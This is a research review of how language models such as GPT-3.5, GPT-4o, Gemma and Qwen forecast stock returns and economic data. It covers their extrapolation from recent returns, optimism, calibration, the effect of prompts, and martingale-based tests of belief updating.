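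The obvious remedy, putting more news into each prompt, doesn't help every model. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compared how models and human forecasters changed their forecasts, giving the models either the latest update or every update since the first forecast. Including every update brought no consistent improvement. With two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, it often made the direction of the changes agree less with the human ones. Today's leading models are far more capable, so the result is mainly a concern for researchers who use small models to save money.

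### After the knowledge cutoff

GPT-3.5's training data ran to September 2021, so the model could have known how most of the events in the sample turned out. Bybee therefore collected *Journal* articles from September 2021 to March 2023 and repeated the comparison with the surveys. This gave 79 weekly readings of the investor poll but only five quarters of professional forecasts, which Bybee pooled across variables. To see what correlations to expect over such a short period, Bybee drew 500 random samples of the same size from the earlier data. The correlations after the cutoff were significant and towards the upper end of those in the random samples.

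Memory of later events can't explain the agreement with surveys in those 18 months. But Bybee did not repeat the tests on later returns or forecast errors for that period, and five quarters would have been far too few for them. The period also included the market decline and inflation of 2022, which would have moved the expectations of almost any reader of the news in the same direction as the surveys.

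### Separating the model from the news

If the model's answers are biased, the bias could come from the model or from the newspaper articles. Bybee notes that GPT-3.5's parameters stayed the same throughout the sample, so the model could not learn from one year to the next as people do. Any bias that depends on recent experience must therefore come from the articles. When journalists write more cheerfully after the market has risen, a model that doesn't adjust for their tone will appear to extrapolate.

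Aditya Chaudhry, a finance professor at Ohio State University, discussed the study in March 2025 and suggested ways to separate a model's prior, which is what it would expect without any news, from the weight it puts on the news. Chaudhry treats each forecast as a weighted average of the prior and the news. A researcher who knows only the forecast can't tell an unusual prior from an unusual weight on the news.

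Chaudhry would measure the model's prior by showing it irrelevant headlines, such as celebrity gossip, and removing the option of answering "uncertain". If 60% of its answers then predict a rise in the S&P 500, its prior is 60%, which the researcher can compare with how often the index rises. In Bybee's data, only 36% of the definite answers about the S&P 500 were "increase", although the index rose greatly between 1984 and 2021. The irrelevant headlines would help to show whether such pessimistic forecasts come from the model's prior or from gloomy news. Swapping the order of "increase" and "decrease" in the prompt would also test whether the model tends to choose the first option.

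Chaudhry proposes testing what the model reacts to with "belief counterfactuals", made-up news that separates things that normally occur together. High stock returns usually coincide with strong growth in companies' cash flows, so optimism after a boom could be a response to either. A researcher could write headlines that combine high returns with weak cash flows, and the reverse, and see which produce higher forecasts. The researcher can give a model as many invented histories as they like, whereas human investors have only the real one to react to. Chaudhry also suggests dropping all articles on one topic, such as inflation, to see whether the remaining answers still predict the professionals' errors.

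To remove the effect of GPT-3.5's memory of later events, Chaudhry also suggests relating its answers to numerical summaries of the same articles made by language models trained only on text from before each date. The part of the answers that these summaries explain should be free of hindsight.

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, used a more direct method and changed the model's internal workings. They first repeated Bybee's comparison with Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model from Google, using news from 2000 to 2021. Its answers were positively and significantly correlated with the professionals' revisions for ten of 13 variables, with coefficients from 0.22 to 0.48. GPT-3.5 is therefore not the only model whose answers agree with surveys. The researchers note that contamination may have affected this agreement, and they use the correlations only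 to confirm that the model's answers make economic sense.

The clearest exception was the three-month Treasury rate, where the correlation was −0.20. During the 2008 financial crisis, Gemma predicted that the rate would rise, while professional forecasters predicted a fall. Gemma attributed the rise to a "flight to safety" and left out the Federal Reserve's rate cuts. That explanation doesn't support the forecast, because investors who rush into Treasury bills push up their price, which lowers their yield.

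Chen and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that breaks the model's internal state into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. When they strengthened the feature most associated with quantitative easing (large-scale bond purchases by a central bank), Gemma predicted a fall and cited the central bank's response. They already knew which way the rate had gone, so the correction shows where the mistake arose but not that anyone could have fixed it at the time. They also found that the model's explanations often don't match the concepts that drive its answers, so there is reason to distrust GPT-3.5's short explanations in Bybee's study.

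The same method can change something close to Chaudhry's prior. When the researchers weakened a feature linked to positive sentiment, Gemma rated fewer news items about companies as good, and higher returns followed the ones it still rated as good. The Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of a portfolio based on the ratings rose from 4.24 to 4.51. Telling the model in the prompt to be less optimistic made the portfolio perform much worse than it did with the unaltered model.

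### Two pieces of news at once

In *Bridging Expectation Signals*, Wang and Liu (2026) replaced real articles with two numbers, so they knew exactly what news the model had received. The model played either a householder forecasting family income or a chief executive forecasting company profits. The prompt gave a previous expectation of 3% growth, followed by two updates, one on the household or company and one on national GDP, each either +5% or −5%. Three models, two roles, four combinations of news and 30 repetitions gave 720 trials.

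They summarised the answers with what they call a behavioural Kalman filter. A standard Kalman filter is a rule for combining an old estimate with new signals according to how reliable each one is. Wang and Liu let the weights take any value and added a term for the two signals acting together:

new forecast = w₀ × old forecast + w₁ × own news + w₂ × national news + w₃ × own news × national news

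For GPT-4o as a householder, the weights were 0.48, 0.65, 0.54 and −0.02. Wang and Liu consider a forecaster rational if the first three weights add up to one and the last is zero, so they interpret the sum of 1.67 here as misreaction to news. The models also gave more weight to household or company news than to national news, which is sensible for someone forecasting their own income or profits.

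It is doubtful that the weights should add up to one, though, because the +5% has two possible meanings. If it is an estimate of next year's growth, any average of 3%, 5% and 5% must lie between 3% and 5%, and GPT-4o's average answer of 7.02% is a clear over-reaction. But Wang and Liu also describe the updates as unexpected changes. A household that expected 3% and then learns of an extra 5% could reasonably forecast 8%. DeepSeek-V3 gave that answer in all 30 trials in the role of a chief executive. Under this reading, the old forecast should have a weight of one, and the weights need not add up to one.

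A follow-up experiment suggests that this ambiguity affected the results. Wang and Liu trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,000 examples in which household or company news had a weight of 0.4 and national news 0.2. These are the average forecasts for the householder, in percent:

| Own news | National news | GPT-4o | Qwen before training | Qwen after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | +5 | 7.02 | 9.58 | 6.00 |
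| −5 | −5 | −4.95 | −6.86 | −0.49 |
| +5 | −5 | 2.38 | 2.92 | 4.00 |
| −5 | +5 | 1.25 | −1.11 | 2.00 |

The trained model seems to have learned almost perfectly to add the news to the old forecast. Three of the four answers in the last column are exactly 3 + 0.4 × own news + 0.2 × national news, and the fourth is half a point away. Wang and Liu conclude instead that training reduced the bias without removing it, because the weights still don't add up to one.

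The w₃ term is negative for GPT-4o because two pieces of bad news lowered its forecast by 7.95 points, while two pieces of good news raised it by only 4.02. This stronger reaction to bad news, whatever its cause, is a simpler explanation than Wang and Liu's, which is that two simultaneous signals weaken each other. Every prompt contained both signals, so the experiment can't show how the models would have reacted to one alone. The trials also have no outcomes, so there are no forecast errors to show which reaction was too strong.

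### Tests of a model's own errors

Very few researchers have run the error-on-revision regression on a model's own numerical forecasts, and none appears to have published one for forecasts made from news. In the clearest direct test, Gao and colleagues used simulated series of numbers, and the slopes for Qwen3-32B indicated over-reaction.

Gao and colleagues also tried to remove the bias, and used the direct test to measure how well each attempt worked. Telling the model that it was a sophisticated rational investor changed almost nothing. An explicit warning against extrapolation moved the slope for the most persistent series from −0.260 to −0.150 but had little effect on the least persistent one. Further training on about 30,000 examples of the best possible forecast brought all the slopes to between −0.073 and −0.027, none of them significantly different from zero. The researchers could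 calculate those forecasts because they had generated the series themselves, but nobody can calculate the best possible forecast from a month of newspaper articles.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) ran a related test in simulated asset markets. It regressed each artificial trader's forecast errors on its forecasts and counted the traders with no significant slope. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the most such traders at every horizon, while most traders based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o made errors that their forecasts predicted. Sampling noise may explain part of this result. A trader can also lack a significant slope because its record is too short or erratic to show one.

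Company earnings would suit a direct test well, because forecasts are in dollars per share and the results are published on a known date. So far researchers have mostly compared accuracy. Li, Tu and Zhou (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, had GPT-4 forecast earnings from press releases issued around its knowledge cutoff and found it significantly less accurate than professional analysts. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) used companies' regulatory filings and found that the best models beat the median analyst in only 40% to 43% of cases. Anchoring the models to the analysts' consensus raised the share of forecasts within the analysts' range from 41% to 60%, but made the forecasts less accurate. To test for under-reaction, a researcher would have to ask for the same earnings figure before and after a filing and compare the change in the forecast with the error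 in the second one.

Live forecasts of economic data could also be used to test for under-reaction. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* attributes many of Qwen3-235B's errors to outdated starting figures that led it to get the direction wrong. These errors resemble under-reaction, but the paper bases its explanation on the model's final estimate before each release. The regression would also need an earlier estimate of the same figure.

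The simulated Survey of Professional Forecasters already has the structure these tests need. Hansen and colleagues collected numerical forecasts with the survey's overlapping horizons, so each outcome has several successive forecasts. According to a summary of their paper, the simulated panel reproduces the human survey's "revision dynamics". A panel can revise as people do and still make errors of a different size, so the errors would need their own regression. A test on newspaper articles would still require new forecasts, because these prompts contained no articles.

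## What do the tests show when a model forecasts from past returns?

Past returns are easier to measure than news. A researcher can give a model only past returns, regress both its forecasts and the actual later returns on them, and compare the results. Chen and colleagues, the team that includes Clifton Green, did this in the most detail. Most of their results are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the figures below come from the December 2025 version of their study unless another date is given.

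### Ranking ten stocks

The team entered GPT-4o in 1,283 Forcerank contests from 2016 and 2017. For each contest, the model received the returns of ten stocks over the past 12 weeks, without names or dates, and ranked the stocks by their expected return in the following week. With the same 10-to-1 scoring as Da and colleagues, the researchers fitted the line

score = a + b₀ × latest week's return + b₁ × return one week earlier + … + b₁₁ × return eleven weeks earlier + residual

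They fitted the same line to the human rankings and to the stocks' actual returns the following week. The table shows how much each changed when a past return was 10 percentage points higher.

| Past return | Human ranking | GPT-4o's ranking | Actual return next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest week | +1.3 places | +3.9 places | +0.1 points |
| One week earlier | +0.2 places | +0.3 places | −0.3 points |
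| Two weeks earlier | +0.2 places | +0.2 places | −0.4 points |
| Three weeks earlier | +0.3 places | +0.1 places | −0.3 points |

GPT-4o relied almost entirely on the latest week's return. When the researchers made the weights shrink by a constant factor with each earlier week, as Da and colleagues had done, the latest week got about 93% of the weight in GPT-4o's rankings and 72% in the human rankings. With 24 weeks of returns in the prompt, the model gave somewhat more weight to the second most recent week, but the latest week still dominated.

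The actual returns gave no reason to rank stocks this way. The 0.1-point effect of the latest week could easily be due to chance. Returns did reverse the moves of the three weeks before that, but GPT-4o almost ignored those weeks. Its mistake was therefore to rely on a number with no detectable value for the forecast, rather than to bet against a known reversal.

In the return predictability test, Chen and colleagues describe the model's rankings as negatively related to later returns, but the evidence is weak. Each place higher in the ranking went with a return 0.0012 percentage points lower per day, with a t-statistic of −0.35. Over a week, the gap between the top and bottom stocks would be about 0.05 percentage points. The researchers also tried using 24 weeks of returns, adding controls for company characteristics, and doing both. Of the four slopes, only the one with both changes was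 significant at the 5% level. The rankings look useless for choosing stocks, but the test does not clearly show that higher-ranked stocks earn lower returns.

GPT-4o's stated confidence in its rankings averaged 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 12 past returns together explained only about 1% of the variation in the next week's returns, so hardly any confidence was justified. Adjusting the rankings for the stated confidence did not make them more accurate.

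### What a forced ranking hides

A ranking puts stocks in order even when the forecaster expects almost no difference between them. Suppose three stocks returned 6%, 1% and −4% last week. One forecaster expects them to return 3%, 0.5% and −2% next week, which is strong extrapolation. Another expects 0.31%, 0.30% and 0.29%, which implies that last week's returns have almost no effect. Both forecasters produce the same ranking, so they get the same coefficients. The 3.9 places in the table therefore measure how consistently GPT-4o sorted stocks by their latest return, not how much it expected that return to continue.

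GPT-4o's forecasts more or less copied last week's ranking of the stocks. When the researchers replaced the returns with each stock's rank in past weeks, ranking one place higher last week meant ranking 0.91 places higher in the forecast, and past ranks explained 84% of the variation in forecast ranks. In the actual results, ranking one place higher last week meant ranking 0.02 places lower the next week, which is indistinguishable from zero.

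Copying can also explain why the model's rankings resembled people's. GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.28 with the human ones. People also favoured last week's winners, ranking a stock 0.30 places higher for each place higher it had been last week, so sorting stocks by their latest return would have matched the human rankings about as well. Once the researchers controlled for past places, the human ranking did not help predict GPT-4o's ranking.

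The smaller human coefficients do not prove that people extrapolate less, because contestants also knew the companies' names and could read the news. Past returns explained only 4% of the variation in their rankings, against 35% for GPT-4o, which had to fill ten places using returns alone. Chen and colleagues partly tested whether this lack of information explained the model's stronger response. They added company data to the prompt, such as market value, trading volume, earnings and the price–earnings ratio, but still no names or news. The effect of a 10-point higher return in the latest week stayed at 3.6 to 3.7 places, so a lack of other numbers was not the main reason.

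People responded more strongly to losses than to gains, but GPT-4o did not. For people, a 10% loss in the latest week lowered a stock's rank by 1.7 places, while a 10% gain raised it by about one. For GPT-4o, the loss lowered it by 3.6 places and the gain raised it by 4.1. A researcher using GPT-4o to stand in for investors would miss their stronger response to losses.

The team then gave GPT-4o the same numbers but called them quarterly changes in companies' cash flows. The latest figure had almost the same effect as before. Chen and colleagues think models learn to extrapolate from what people write about finance. A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-4o gives priority to the last column when asked to continue a table of numbers.

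### Before and after the knowledge cutoff

GPT-4o's training data probably covered the stock market of 2016 and 2017. Removing names and dates makes it harder for the model to recognise a stock, but Chen and colleagues also ran new contests before and after its knowledge cutoff, which they put at December 2023. Each week they drew two sets of ten stocks from each of 11 industries. A 10-point higher return in the latest week raised a stock by 2.3 places in the model's ranking in the contests from March to December 2023, and by 2.6 places in those from spring to November 2024.

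Knowledge of the outcomes therefore can't explain why GPT-4o favours recent winners. But the comparison covers only how the model ranked stocks. The researchers did not report whether the rankings made after the cutoff predicted returns, and eight or nine months would have been a short period to test that.

### Forecasts for the whole market

In another task, GPT-4o received the last 12 monthly returns of the S&P 500 and predicted whether the market would rise, stay flat or fall over the next six months. The question is modeled on the one in the American Association of Individual Investors poll. The researchers repeated it for each of 438 months from 1987 to 2024 and scored a predicted rise as 1, no change as 0 and a fall as −1. The objection to forced rankings does not apply here because the model could answer "no change".

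After a month in which the market had gained 5 points more, GPT-4o's score was 0.46 higher and the poll's balance of bulls over bears was 0.07 higher. Most of this more than sixfold difference comes from the scales, because each of the model's answers must be −1, 0 or 1, while the poll averages many people's answers. Relative to the usual variation in each series, the model's response was about 1.6 times as large as the poll's (0.64 versus 0.39 standard deviations).

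None of the 12 past monthly returns significantly predicted the market's return over the next six months. The index gained 0.73% a month on average, so someone with only this information should have answered "up" every time. GPT-4o answered "up" in only about half of the months, and past returns explained 69% of the variation in its answers. This result is better evidence of over-extrapolation than the rankings, because the right answer was available and did not depend on recent returns.

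Chen and colleagues repeated the market task with three other models. The table shows how much each model's score changes when a past monthly return is 5 points higher.

| Model | Latest month | One month earlier | Correlation with GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.46 | 0.27 | |
| o1-preview (2024) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

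Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest of the four models, responded most to the latest month's return. Although OpenAI trained o1-preview to reason at length before answering, that model responded about as much as GPT-4o.

### Series with known persistence

The right forecast for real returns is somewhat uncertain, so the team also tested GPT-4o on simulated returns. They generated these with the same kind of rule that Afrouzi and colleagues used, varied the persistence ρ from −0.9 to 0.9, and matched the average and variability of actual market returns. GPT-4o again received 12 monthly returns and forecast the market's direction over six months.

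Under this rule, an extra point of return last month changes the expected return by ρ points next month, ρ² points the month after, and so on. Over six months this adds up to ρ + ρ² + … + ρ⁶. The table compares that sum with GPT-4o's response to the latest month's return. The two are on different scales, so only the pattern down each column matters.

| Persistence ρ | Correct change in the six-month return | GPT-4o's coefficient on the latest month |
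|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | −0.2 | 5.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 6.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | 4.2 | 6.6 |

The correct response rises steeply with persistence, while GPT-4o's response hardly changes. Twelve months are too few to tell a persistence of 0 from 0.3, but usually enough to tell 0 from 0.9. A persistence of −0.9 is a weaker test than it looks, because high and low months alternate and nearly cancel out over half a year.

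Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that GPT-4o, like people, over-extrapolates most when persistence is low, but any forecaster who responds the same way regardless of persistence would show this pattern. People in Afrouzi and colleagues' experiment did adjust to persistence, though not enough.

Some other models have done better on simulated series. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, models received a chart of 40 past values and gave numerical forecasts. The models classed as smaller in the study (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) overstated persistence much as people do. The larger models, released in 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro), came close to the correct persistence when they forecast one step ahead. They overstated it when they forecast five steps ahead, and also at one step when the prompt described the kind of rule that had generated the series.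 Extrapolation can therefore depend on the forecast horizon and the prompt as well as the model.

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) also compared models with people, using an experiment on forecasts of customer demand. Like people, the models over-reacted when demand was stable and under-reacted when it was unstable, but every model reacted less than people did.

### Optimism and overconfidence

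Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for numerical forecasts, because a ranking or a yes-no answer can't show whether forecasts are too high on average. They drew 500 cases from 1926 to 2023, each a single stock in a single month, and gave the model up to ten years of the stock's monthly returns. They asked for next month's expected return, plus the same low and high figures as in the CFO survey, and got 485 usable answers.

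| | Average in the history supplied | GPT-4o's average forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected monthly return | 1.38% | 2.00% | 1.12% |
| Low figure (10th percentile) | −10.7% | −10.8% | |
| High figure (90th percentile) | 14.1% | 10.3% | |
| Share of outcomes inside the range | 78% | 69% | |

A return of 2% a month compounds to about 27% a year. The forecasts were significantly higher than the historical averages, but the gap between the forecasts and the actual returns had a p-value of 0.11, because monthly stock returns vary so much that even 500 of them leave a wide margin of error. In the February 2025 version of the study, which used 10,000 cases, the average forecast was 2.2% and the average actual return was 1.15%, a clearly significant difference.

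The model also gave higher forecasts to stocks with higher historical average returns, but the forecasts differed by less than the averages did. The researchers interpret this as stronger optimism about stocks with poor histories. Some narrowing of the differences is good practice, though. If a stock's monthly returns have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, its average over 120 months has a standard error of about one point, which is nearly as large as the typical average itself. A careful forecaster would therefore move each stock's average most of the way towards the average for all stocks. GPT-4o erred by moving towards too high a number, since its forecasts tended to exceed the historical average even for stocks with good records.

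GPT-4o's 80% range was too narrow, mostly at the top. It contained about 70% of returns, with 19% above the high figure and 11% below the low one. The model was therefore too pessimistic about the best months, even though it was too optimistic about the average month. It still did much better than the CFOs studied by Ben-David and colleagues, whose ranges contained only 36% of outcomes. But the model had ten years of data in its prompt and could have copied the historical percentiles, which would have contained 78%.

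The February 2025 version reported that 76.9% of outcomes fell within GPT-4o's range. The historical percentiles did about equally well in both samples, so unusually volatile outcomes can't explain the drop to 69%. The prompt may have changed, or OpenAI may have updated the model under the same name. Either way, it would be unwise to treat one figure as a lasting property of GPT-4o.

The format of the data mattered even more. GPT-4o's forecasts were 1.76 percentage points a month higher when it received a bar chart of past returns than when it received a line chart of prices. They were above the historical average with return charts and below it with price charts, while people showed the reverse pattern. Asking for a return instead of a price raised people's forecasts but made little difference to GPT-4o's.

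GPT-4o also extrapolated less when it ranked the Forcerank stocks from price charts instead of a table. With charts, a 10-point higher return in the latest week raised a stock by 0.6 places, compared with 3.9 with the table, and returns in earlier weeks had nearly as much effect as the latest week's. Past weekly returns explained only 2% of the variation in the chart-based rankings. GPT-4o may have relied on other features of the charts or misread them.

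### What better prompts achieve

GPT-4o can define extrapolation bias and summarise the research on return reversals when asked, but it doesn't apply this knowledge in its forecasts. When asked to explain its forecasts for the S&P 500, it mostly cited recent gains and upward momentum. Chen and colleagues tried four additions to the prompt for the market task. The table shows how much GPT-4o's score changes when the latest monthly return is 5 points higher.

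| Addition to the prompt | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.46 |
| Think step by step | 0.45 |
| Apply a suitable model to the data | 0.38 |
| Avoid human biases | 0.48 |
| Summary of Greenwood and Shleifer's findings | 0.31 |

The summary of Greenwood and Shleifer, which included an instruction to consider whether the pattern would reverse, worked best. It reduced the model's response to the latest month by about a third and its total response to all 12 months by about a quarter. In the February 2025 version, the best reduction was about 40%. The general warning about human biases did not lower the response to the latest month but reduced the total response by about a fifth.

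Similar additions did little to improve forecasts for individual stocks. The average forecast stayed 0.56 to 0.87 percentage points above the historical average, and the forecast range contained at most 72% of outcomes. Asking for the probability of each of nine ranges of return, which makes people less optimistic, did not help GPT-4o either. When the researchers asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years instead of next month's return, the forecasts averaged 4.11% a month, enough to multiply an investment about 125 times in a decade. The model may have misunderstood the question, but an investor who asked it would still have received that answer.

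### Forecasts in percent

The best check on the rankings is a study by Gao and colleagues that asked for numerical forecasts. They gave Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, the last 12 monthly returns of S&P 500 companies, without names or dates, and asked for next month's return. The model could have given every stock the same forecast. The test covered 51,724 forecasts for 2016 to 2024.

When a stock's latest monthly return was 10 percentage points higher, Qwen's forecast for the next month was 3.9 points higher, but the actual return was about 0.5 points lower. The forecasts ranked stocks by last month's return and also implied that a large part of the difference between them would persist, which it did not. This is the strongest evidence that a model over-extrapolates from stock returns, because the forecasts and outcomes are in the same units.

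Gao and colleagues also regressed the actual returns on the forecasts. A good forecast would have a slope of 1, but the slope was −0.074, with a t-statistic of −2.05. The negative sign is less certain than it looks because the regression allows each company its own constant, and so compares each forecast with the company's average over all nine years, which nobody knew at the time. The researchers left out these constants only for two modified prompts, where the slopes were −0.029 and −0.039, neither distinguishable from zero. All of these slopes are far below 1, so the forecasts contained almost no usable information about which stocks would do better.

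Using the forecasts would have been less accurate than giving every stock the same average forecast. The forecasts had a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for the actual returns. If the slope is about zero, using the forecasts raises the mean squared error by their variance, or about a quarter.

Qwen's forecasts averaged 1.1% a month, the same as the actual returns, so they were not too optimistic on average. Although the samples differ, GPT-4o's optimism does not seem to be common to all models, whereas both models extrapolated from past returns.

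Prompts had mixed effects on Qwen too. Telling it to act as a sophisticated rational investor raised its response to the latest month from 3.9 points to 4.3. Warning it against extrapolation lowered the response to 2.3, a larger reduction than the best prompt achieved with GPT-4o. The forecasts still did not predict returns. Further training on actual returns made the response negative.

### The models of 2026

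Nobody appears to have published these regressions for the leading models of 2026. The closest evidence comes from *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), which tested GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.3. The models predicted a gain in 69% to 70% of cases, but only 51% of outcomes were gains. Their typical forecast was about 0.4 times as large as the actual move. The paper describes both results as weaknesses.

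Neither result proves a bias. If every stock has a slightly better than even chance of rising, the best guess is "gain" every time, even though only 51% of stocks rise. The forecasts are optimistic only if their average exceeds the average return. Good forecasts should also be small when returns are hard to predict. A good forecast that explains 4% of the variance in returns has a standard deviation only 0.2 times that of the returns, and a ratio of 0.4 would require it to explain 16%. By that standard the forecasts were probably too large, although the study's scoring rewards larger ones.

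In the last of the study's three test periods, a simple momentum rule, which bets that recent winners will keep winning, scored 42.5. GPT-5.6 scored 38.6, Claude Fable 5 scored 36.2 and GLM-5.3 scored 28.1. Extrapolating from past returns therefore beat all three models on those tasks, so a future test of whether they extrapolate too much would need to estimate how much past returns predicted later ones in the same sample.

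The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) finds no firm evidence that language models extend a series of numbers more accurately than specialised forecasting models. It cites one study of several systems that combined a language model with other components, in which removing the language model left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

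## Can a model's changes of mind be tested before the outcome is known?

All the tests so far need the outcome, so a researcher has to wait for it or use an old question whose answer the model may have seen in training. The alternative is to test only how the forecasts change. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance today but expects to say 65% tomorrow, a rational forecaster in the same position would already say 65%. Tomorrow's news may still move a rational forecast up or down, but the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities given what the forecaster knows today, must average zero. This is called the martingale property.

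Upward and downward revisions don't have to be equally likely or equally large. A forecaster at 90% might have an 8 in 9 chance of rising to 95% and a 1 in 9 chance of falling to 50%, which averages out to 90%. The size of a revision can also be predictable. Before an important jobs report, a forecaster can expect a big change without knowing which way it will go.

Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, show how this relates to accuracy. They call a sequence of forecasts of one event calibrated if each forecast is the correct probability given all the forecasts so far. A sequence is calibrated if and only if it is a martingale when the outcome is added at the end. The forecast error is therefore the last revision, from the final forecast to the outcome. The error-on-revision regression checks whether an earlier revision predicts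 it. A test without outcomes leaves out this last revision, so researchers can run it immediately, but it shows only whether the forecasts are consistent with one another.

### Two tests that need no outcome

One test is a regression of the change in belief on the belief before the change:

change in belief = a + M × prior belief + residual

For a rational forecaster, a and M are both zero. If beliefs of 80% typically rise to 85% and beliefs of 20% typically fall to 15%, M is 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17. A positive M means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, while a negative M means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise.

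A negative M suggests over-reaction, in which earlier news pushes the belief too far and later news brings it back. A positive M may mean either that the forecaster is growing more convinced of a view without good reason or that they were too cautious at the start. For example, someone who says 60% when the evidence supports 80% will tend to move up as they take in more of it.

The other test comes from Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, movement on average equals the reduction in uncertainty.

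Their example is an observer who watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the chance of two heads.

| Tosses | Belief | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.3125 | 0.1875 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.3125 | 0.1875 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| Average | | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

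Movement and reduction in uncertainty differ in every row but have the same average. If the observer over-reacted to a first head by going to 70% instead of 50%, average movement would be 0.2775, about 48% more than the reduction in uncertainty.

If a belief goes from p to q in one step, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty equals (2p − 1) × (p − q). A rational forecaster's q averages p, so this difference averages zero. The difference is positive when a belief moves back towards 50%, so excess movement means that beliefs tend to return towards 50%, where uncertainty is greatest. If the belief starts at exactly 50%, the difference is always zero, so the test would not detect a forecaster who always goes from 50% to 75%.

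A single sequence of forecasts seldom shows that a forecaster is irrational. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a voter, Abigail, whose estimate of the chance of a Republican victory goes from 35% to 54%, then 78%, then 44%. The movement is 0.21, while uncertainty rises slightly, from 0.23 to 0.25. Three surprising pieces of news could lead a rational person to make these erratic-looking changes. For a question that starts at 50% and is eventually settled, their bound allows rationality to be rejected at the 5% level only if movement exceeds 2.69. In practice, researchers pool many sequences.

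Augenblick and Rabin did this for more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20% higher than the reduction in uncertainty. In sports betting on the exchange Betfair, movement and uncertainty reduction were almost equal after they removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

The comparison suits probabilities because they always lie between 0 and 1. A forecast of inflation in percent has no such bounds, so a large revision could be reasonable if the forecaster was very uncertain. To apply the test to inflation forecasts, a researcher would also have to ask how uncertain the forecaster was at the start and the end.

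### Reasoning without new evidence

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, ran the regression on six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, and named the slope M the Martingale Score. The models answered forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, judged contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and used a paper's abstract and reviews to predict whether a machine-learning conference would accept it. They either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of themselves. They received no outside evidence while they reasoned, so the study tests how they handle their own arguments.

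Models often state their confidence unreliably, so the researchers had a judge, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assign a probability after each step. They also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the question. Some models got no system prompt, some were told to consider that they might be wrong, and some were told to argue only for what they already believed. This gave 54 combinations of model, topic and prompt for step-by-step reasoning, and M was positive in 51 of them. These are the averages over the six models:

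| System prompt | Forecasting | r/ChangeMyView | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Consider that you may be wrong | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.087 |
| Argue only for your existing belief | 0.062 | 0.112 | −0.002 |

He et al. call this pattern belief entrenchment. The small slopes for forecasting compound because they apply to every step of the reasoning. At 0.031 per step, a 20-point gap between two beliefs would widen to about 27 points after ten steps.

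The prompts had the expected effect on forecasts, which supports the measure, but not in paper review. All three negative slopes occurred in paper review when the prompt told models to defend their existing belief, and two of them were significant. He and colleagues report an average of 0.086 for paper review, but that figure matches their results only if the negative slopes are counted as positive. With the signs kept, the average is 0.057.

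Debate also gave different results in forecasting, where 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none of the 18 was significant. The evidence of entrenchment in forecasts therefore comes from step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, was the least entrenched overall, so the results may not carry over to the reasoning models that most people now use.

He and colleagues then compared M with the Brier score, the mean squared error of a probability forecast. Combinations with an M further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. For step-by-step forecasts, the Brier score was just below 0.25 at an M of zero and just above it at an M of 0.04. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, so these models did about as well as guessing at either level. The researchers report that the link remains after they control for factors such as the model and the prompt, but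 that they did not find it in paper review. The link is also only a correlation, and something else about a model or prompt could worsen both scores.

### Over-reaction to experimental results

These studies measure beliefs by having a judge read a text, and noise in the judge's readings looks like over-reaction, as it does in the error-on-revision regression. If the true beliefs have variance V and the noise has variance s, a rational forecaster has a slope of −s/(V + s). Noise also adds 2s to the movement at every step. Augenblick and Rabin derived this effect on movement but did not correct for it, partly because random changes in a person's actual beliefs are themselves a departure from rationality.

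Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, corrected both tests. For the regression, they used the reading from one round earlier as an instrument:

M = covariance(next change, previous belief) / covariance(current belief, previous belief)

The previous reading has its own noise, but that noise appears in neither the current belief nor the next change. To correct the movement test, the researchers used the fact that a reading that is too high creates a rise followed by a fall. A rational forecaster's true changes are uncorrelated, so the researchers estimated the noise from how much the measured changes tend to reverse, and subtracted it. If a model really does overshoot and then reverse, this also subtracts some of the genuine over-reaction, which makes over-reaction harder to find.

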